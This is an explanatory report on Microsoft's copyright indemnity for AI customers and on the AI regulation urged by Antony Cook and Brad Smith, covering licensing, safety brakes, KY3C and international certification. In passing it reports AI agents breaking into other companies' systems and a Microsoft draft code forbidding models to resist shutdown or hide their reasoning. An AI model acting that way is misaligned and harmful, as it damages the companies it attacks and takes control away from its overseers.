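A defeat for developers could still affect ordinary customers. A court might order a developer to withdraw a model, and Microsoft would then have to find a substitute or end the service. Developers that had to buy licences for their training data would probably pass on some of the cost. The copyright commitment would not apply in either case, because there would be no claim against the customer for Microsoft to defend.

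The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft could affect customers more directly. They were still pending in November 2026, according to Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026). In its original complaint, The New York Times accused the companies' products of reproducing its articles almost word for word. It also argued that the companies contributed to any copyright infringement users committed through such output. A ruling for the newspaper on that argument could establish that users infringe too, which would be worse for customers than a ruling against the companies over training.

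Newman and Sawicki expect suits over output to be "the next wave of litigation", and it is not yet clear who would be liable under US law. Under a test that courts developed for early internet companies, the direct infringer is whoever chooses to make the copy. A shop is directly liable if its staff make the copies, but not if customers make them on a self-service photocopier. Generative AI doesn't fit either case well, because neither the user who writes the prompt nor the provider that builds the system chooses the passage that comes back. If courts mostly hold providers liable, customers will need an indemnity less, although a customer who publishes the copied passage would still be at risk for distributing it.

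In November 2025, in *GEMA v OpenAI*, a case brought by a German music rights society, the Munich Regional Court ruled that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine songs, and that both the stored lyrics and the chatbot's reproduction of them infringed copyright. The court held OpenAI responsible rather than its users because simple prompts were enough to produce the lyrics. The ruling is reassuring for someone who types a question into a chatbot, but it would not necessarily protect a business that put the lyrics on its own website. It was open to appeal.

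### Have customers needed the indemnity?

Some businesses that build on other companies' models have been sued over output. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court in China ordered the operator of an image-generating website to pay 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) because the site, which used another company's model, produced pictures of the superhero Ultraman. In October 2024 the publisher Dow Jones sued Perplexity, an AI search company that uses outside models alongside its own, for copying news articles and reproducing them in its answers.

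Both defendants sold AI services to the public, so rights holders could easily find the output. A company that uses Copilot for internal memos is much less visible. Perplexity's case also suggests a limit to Microsoft's commitment. If a customer's application retrieves articles and gives them to the model, those articles are input, and Microsoft could refuse to defend the customer if it had no right to use them.

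It is unclear whether anyone has invoked Microsoft's commitment. A customer who receives a letter from a publisher's lawyer can pass it to Microsoft, which can settle before anyone sues, and outsiders might never hear of it. The lack of a well-known case therefore doesn't settle how much the promise is worth.

One view is that the risk is small. Filters block some copied text, most business writing never reaches the people whose work it might resemble, and rights holders have so far preferred to sue the developers, who have more money. On this view, the indemnity is cheap for Microsoft to offer and adds little to what a customer buys. Foley reported in 2023 that Microsoft 365 Copilot would cost $360 per user per year, or $360,000 for a company with 1,000 users. If that company had a one in 1,000 chance each year of facing a $1 million copyright case, full cover would be worth about $1,000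 a year on average, less than 0.3 per cent of the subscription. These odds are invented, but if they were 100 times worse, the cover would still be worth only a little over a quarter of the price.

The other view is that the promise is untested. If Microsoft has handled claims privately, customers can't see how strictly it interprets "should know" or "sufficient rights", or how often it accepts a customer's testing report. The history of file sharing also suggests that a lack of early claims may not last. The record industry sued Napster, which ran the best-known service, in 1999, but didn't begin suing individual users in large numbers until 2003.

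The first view seems right for most office work, where an average loss of a few dollars per user would not justify much legal effort. It is less safe for a company whose application shows AI-generated text to thousands of people. That company is easier to find and could face claims over many works at once. It also has to meet the most conditions, and it can't wait until it is sued to do the testing Microsoft requires.

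## What AI regulation does Cook argue for, in the Asia-Pacific and elsewhere?

Cook wants governments to regulate AI according to risk, to tell companies what results they must achieve rather than how to achieve them, and to accept each other's safety certificates. He argued for this most fully in a March 2024 interview with an Egyptian business magazine. Microsoft had already set out most of these positions as policy under Brad Smith's name, so Cook's statements are a better guide to what the company wants from governments than to his own views.

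### From trust to specific rules

In 2019, when he was a Microsoft lawyer in Singapore, Cook wrote an article arguing that people would have to trust AI before they benefited from it, and that its makers would have to earn that trust. He cited a survey of Asia-Pacific consumers by Microsoft and the research firm IDC, in which 43% of respondents said governments should lead on AI policy and ethics and 35% said technology companies should. They were happy for AI to suggest a film or a route to work, but wanted people to keep control of decisions like hiring.

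Cook asked in the article who would regulate AI, but answered only that business, government, researchers and non-profit groups must work together. The survey doesn't settle the question either, because the eight-point lead for governments is modest and doesn't show what the rules should be.

By June 2023 he had specific proposals to promote. When he promised customers that Microsoft would press for "effective and interoperable" regulation, he referred them to *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, which Microsoft had published two weeks earlier with a foreword by Smith. It has five points:

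1. Build on government safety frameworks, such as the one from NIST.
2. Require "safety brakes", meaning ways for people to slow or stop the system, in AI that controls critical infrastructure such as power grids.
3. Give different legal duties to those who build applications, those who develop powerful models and those who run the data centres.
4. Make AI more transparent, and give academics and non-profits access to it.
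5. Use AI in public-private partnerships to deal with social problems.

KY3C, the idea that Cook offered to apply with customers, comes from the third and fourth points. Banks must verify who their customers are, assess how risky each one is, and monitor transactions for signs of crime. Microsoft proposed three similar duties for AI:

- **Know your cloud.** The developer of a powerful model must know which data centres it runs on, and use only licensed ones.
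- **Know your customer.** For sensitive uses, the company that deals directly with a customer must know who is using the model. This could be the developer, the application provider or the cloud operator.
- **Know your content.** The public should be able to tell when AI has made or altered something like a video, through a label or other mark.

A cloud operator can see when a customer buys enough computing power to train a large model, much as a bank can see a large transfer, and Microsoft suggested that operators might report such purchases to a regulator. The comparison with banking is weaker for what customers do with a finished model, because a company may have to read their prompts to monitor it, and those can contain medical records or business secrets. The blueprint does not say who should collect and keep data on customers.

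Cook's version was also milder than the blueprint's, in which Microsoft asked governments to make the three duties law. Cook offered to help customers apply the duties as part of the AI Assurance Program, which would have prepared those businesses for rules that mostly didn't exist yet.

The blueprint's most demanding proposal was a licence for "highly capable" models. A developer would notify a regulator before a large training run, look for dangerous capabilities, have internal and external experts test the model before release, and monitor it afterwards. Microsoft admitted that it is hard to define which models should need a licence. It suggested starting with the amount of computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but an imperfect guide, and moving soon to a test of what a model can do. Fortune (2023) reported that the models' data centres would need licences too. Smith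 told a conference in Britain that a powerful model should pass a safety review "just like an aeroplane, a bus, and an automobile", according to City AM's *Microsoft rallies behind licensing regime for AI firms to ensure safety*. That September, in Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023), he asked the US Congress to put safety brakes and KY3C into federal law.

### What Cook told emerging economies

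The Egyptian interview, Business Monthly's *AI's Impact On Daily Life With Antony Cook, Microsoft VP* (2024), is mostly about countries that buy AI rather than develop it. Cook said regulation should be risk-based, with the most effort going into the most dangerous uses. He also said it should be "outcomes-focused", so a law might forbid a hiring tool to discriminate without prescribing how its maker must test for this. Finally, he said regulation should be adaptable and in line with international standards.

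The second quality, a focus on outcomes, is the most debatable for his audience. Rules about outcomes stay useful longer than rules about methods, because the methods change every few months. But outcome rules are harder to enforce. An official can check in an afternoon whether a company has filed a test report. Finding out whether its tool discriminates takes data and statisticians that a small regulator may not have.

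Cook supported the European Union's AI Act, then close to final adoption, for its risk-based framework. He praised its focus on a clear list of high-risk uses and specific prohibited ones, and urged lawmakers to keep both. He also said there was no single right way to govern AI and that each country should consider its own values. He repeated the blueprint's five points but did not mention licences.

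Cook was more direct about infrastructure. He said governments should write national AI strategies, invest in broadband and teach digital skills. He also said they should remove "roadblocks" to the public cloud, which is computing that companies like Microsoft rent out over the internet. This, he said, required national cloud-first policies or regulations, which normally make public bodies consider renting computing before they buy their own.

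There is a reasonable argument for this advice. Few governments can afford a data centre full of AI chips, and renting lets a ministry try a tool without buying hardware. Smith (2023) had told the US Senate that countries that lead in adopting a technology often do better than those that invent it. But Microsoft is one of the largest sellers of public cloud services, and this advice would benefit it more directly than anything else in the interview. Cook didn't discuss the risks for the buyer, such as depending on a foreign supplier, having difficulty switching to another, or losing access if the supplier's government restricts it. A finance minister should probably confirm the advice with someone who doesn't sell cloud services before acting on it.

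### How good is the comparison with aviation?

Cook's main international proposal was a framework for countries to accept one another's safety certificates for AI systems. He compared it to the common standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which allow an aeroplane to fly from Cairo to Cape Town without being refitted. Microsoft used almost the same words about a flight from London to New York in its British booklet, so the company adapts this argument for each audience. In the booklet, Microsoft also suggests that high-risk AI could need new international agencies modelled on ICAO. Cook didn't propose such agencies in Egypt.

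Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, each country, rather than ICAO, certifies the planes on its own register, and the others must accept the certificate if it meets ICAO's minimum standards. The system therefore needs a treaty, agreed standards and regulators who trust one another. AI has no such treaty, and governments have not agreed on how safe a model must be or how to measure that safety.

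AI also differs from aircraft in ways that a treaty wouldn't change. A plane does the same job in Cairo and Cape Town, but a language model might draft emails in one city and screen job applicants in the other. Microsoft itself says in its blueprint that the impact of AI "can vary markedly in different settings". Governments also disagree about what a chatbot may say on religion or politics, whereas they all want planes not to crash.

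Even in aviation, countries sometimes stop recognizing each other's safety decisions. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, China and many other countries grounded the plane in March 2019 while the American regulator still considered it safe. European officials later did their own review and cleared the plane about two months after the Americans had.

Mutual recognition seems most plausible for tests of a model's dangerous capabilities, such as whether it can help someone make a biological weapon, because almost every government wants the same answer and the model is the same on both sides of a border. Mutual recognition is much less plausible for a tool that decides who gets a loan, because the result depends on local data and law. Cook said that frontier models (the most advanced ones) were a special concern, but he applied the comparison to AI systems in general.

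Microsoft would save money under such a system, since it sells the same products in many countries and would have to certify them only once. Emerging economies could also gain, because a country with few specialists could rely on another country's tests. The drawback is that whoever writes the common standard would decide for everyone. Cook answered that Africa must take part in the negotiations and that AI governance "should not be left to certain countries alone". This is sensible, but taking part doesn't give Egypt as much influence as the countries where companies develop the leading models.

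### What Cook has argued in Asia-Pacific forums

APEC has 21 members, including the United States, China and Russia. They decide by consensus, and their decisions are not legally binding. APEC can publish principles, run training and set up voluntary schemes for members, but it can't force a government to change its law or punish a government for ignoring a declaration.

As chair of the National Center for APEC, which represents American companies in the forum's work, Cook said in its anniversary interview that consistent standards on data privacy and cybersecurity could make it easier to develop and use AI across borders. A company that wants to build a model from customer records in five countries, for example, may have to satisfy five privacy laws, some of which restrict sending the records abroad. He also valued APEC for training officials and bringing governments and companies together.

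APEC's privacy scheme is a closer precedent than civil aviation for what Cook wants from APEC, but a less encouraging one. In 2011, APEC leaders endorsed the Cross-Border Privacy Rules, under which a company is certified against a common standard that its home authorities enforce. Joining was voluntary, and by 2020 only nine of the 21 members had joined. In those nine, certification did not replace national privacy law.

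On 30 October 2025, Cook spoke at the APEC CEO Summit in Gyeongju, South Korea, in a session on cooperation between governments and business. The Asia Business Daily's *MS Stresses 'Responsibility Toward the Market' Amid AI Expansion... TikTok Highlights 'Trust'* (2025) reported that much of the speech was about Microsoft's spending, including $4 billion for its Elevate training program and $5 billion linked to green energy. On risks such as deepfakes, he said Microsoft gave its partners more than 30 safety tools.

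Cook came closest to discussing regulation when he spoke about responsibility for harmful content. He wanted governments and civil society to work out how to balance responsibility between the platforms that carry such content and the people who create it, protecting citizens without hindering innovation. The newspaper does not report him calling for licences, safety brakes or mutual recognition. He also said the main lesson of earlier technological revolutions was "not to widen the gap". This is an argument for spreading AI quickly and fairly, which suits both the forum's interest in growth and Microsoft's interest in sales.

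China hosted APEC in 2026. At a forum in Chengdu in July, the members adopted a statement in which they "encourage economies to engage in experience sharing" on responsible AI (APEC, 2026). The CEO summit followed in Shenzhen on 17 and 18 November, and the leaders met on 18 and 19 November (ChinaTechNews, *High stakes in the tech capital*, 2026). Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired the senior officials' meetings, said members had reached "an important consensus" on AI (AsiaOne, *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*, 2026). Members had less room to agree on harder questions such as export controls, which an American official said beforehand the United States does not negotiate (Stan, *China's tech bosses and Musk head to Shenzhen for APEC CEO summit*, 2026).

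There seems to be no public report of Cook speaking in Shenzhen. He may well have attended, since the association he chairs usually organises American companies' participation in the CEO summit.

### Smith's proposals of 2026

Smith has been much more outspoken than Cook in 2026. In July, soon after the Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw two models over a cybersecurity risk, he complained that the United States had "regulation without transparent or complete rules" (Stan, *Brad Smith*, 2026). Smith thought the government was right to act but had used the wrong tool. He told Fortune (2026) that "the government doesn't have the tools it needs" and that it should avoid being heavy-handed.

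In October he told the BBC that a washing machine was subject to more safety rules than AI. *Microsoft's Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK* (Constantin, 2026) lists his three proposed measures: an emergency brake, mandatory incident reports, and approval by government evaluators before a frontier model is released. The table compares them with the earlier proposals.

| Issue | Microsoft's blueprint, May 2023 | Cook, March 2024 | Smith, October 2026 |
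|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency brake | Required for AI that controls critical infrastructure | Same | Extended to AI that controls autonomous devices |
| Check before release | Licence from a new agency for highly capable models | Mentions certification, without details | Approval of frontier models by government evaluators |
| Incidents | Developers share safety information with the regulator | Not mentioned | Companies must write reports and tell victims when an AI agent breaks into their systems |
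| International rules | Cooperation between countries with shared safety goals | Mutual recognition of certificates | Global safety rules, with Britain in the lead |

Two of the three measures are old. The blueprint already included the brake, with a second one in the data centre, and Smith had been comparing AI models to aeroplanes since 2023. The main addition is the duty to tell victims, which resembles laws that require companies to disclose data breaches. The need for it is easier to see now that AI agents have broken into other companies' systems.

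Smith has also changed his mind about how much companies can do voluntarily. Microsoft wrote in its British booklet that "we'll all move faster" by working with others voluntarily while formal rules were being prepared. Smith now considers voluntary pledges a good step but no longer enough. He wants Britain to lead because he thinks its AI Security Institute is the best in the world at testing models, and because the US government views Britain more favourably than the EU. Cook's emphasis was different two years earlier, when he praised the AI Act.

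Microsoft has taken some voluntary steps. It agreed to work with American and British government institutes on testing, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that in September 2026 the company published a draft code of conduct forbidding its models to resist being shut down or to hide their reasoning.

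Cook doesn't seem to have commented publicly on Smith's 2026 proposals. They are compatible with what he said in Egypt, since a government can inspect a few frontier models closely and leave most other uses alone. They fit less well with his preference for rules about outcomes, because a developer that needs approval before release has to satisfy the evaluators' methods as well as reach a safe result.

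### Do these rules favour Microsoft?

Critics of licensing say it protects the companies that are already ahead. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the research team Google Brain, argued in October 2023 that some large companies were exaggerating the dangers of AI to get rules that would hurt open-source competitors. The suspicion persisted in 2026, when The Express Tribune's *Microsoft president says milk faces more regulation than AI* noted a debate over whether executives who want to slow AI down are really trying to preserve their firms' lead.

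Microsoft replies in the blueprint that model licences would apply only to a small number of frontier models and leave the rest of the "rich ecosystem" alone. Data-centre licences would be open to companies other than the giant cloud providers. An electricity company could qualify with its own data centre, a model developer could build one, and developers would have several vendors to choose from.

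This is a fair answer to the charge that Microsoft wants to shut others out by law, but it doesn't address cost. Security audits, outside testing and monitoring cost a small data-centre operator a larger share of its revenue than they cost Microsoft, which already does much of this work. The cost of a licence is a weaker objection for frontier developers, who spend billions on computing.

The objection is strongest for open models, which anyone can download and run. Microsoft's plan would allow highly capable models to run only in licensed data centres, with monitoring after release. A developer can't monitor a model on someone else's computer or know who its users are, so the plan would probably rule out open release of these models. Whether that is a flaw depends on how dangerous they are. If one could help a novice make a biological weapon, the law would be meant to prevent its open release.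 But Microsoft, which sells access to closed models through its cloud, would gain from the restriction either way.

The other criticism concerns the AI Act. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that Microsoft and Google had lobbied European officials to put the strictest duties on companies that choose to use AI for something high-risk, rather than on those that build general-purpose models. Smith spoke in Brussels later that month. In *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* (Smith, 2023), he wrote that managing the risks of AI deserved as much determination as pursuing its benefits. That principle leaves open who should manage the risks. The British booklet argues more specifically that those closest to decisions about design, deployment and use can best reduce the risks because they best understand the context. It also accepts separate obligations for the most capable models.

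The company's argument is sound for many uses. Only the hospital knows whether it is using a model to write letters or to decide which patients a doctor sees first. But the hospital can't inspect how the developer trained the model, so it can't fix a fault that comes from training. The final Act reflects both points by placing duties on companies that develop general-purpose models and on those that use AI in high-risk settings. Cook's praise for a clear list of high-risk uses fits Microsoft's lobbying position, which would have left more of the work to its own customers.
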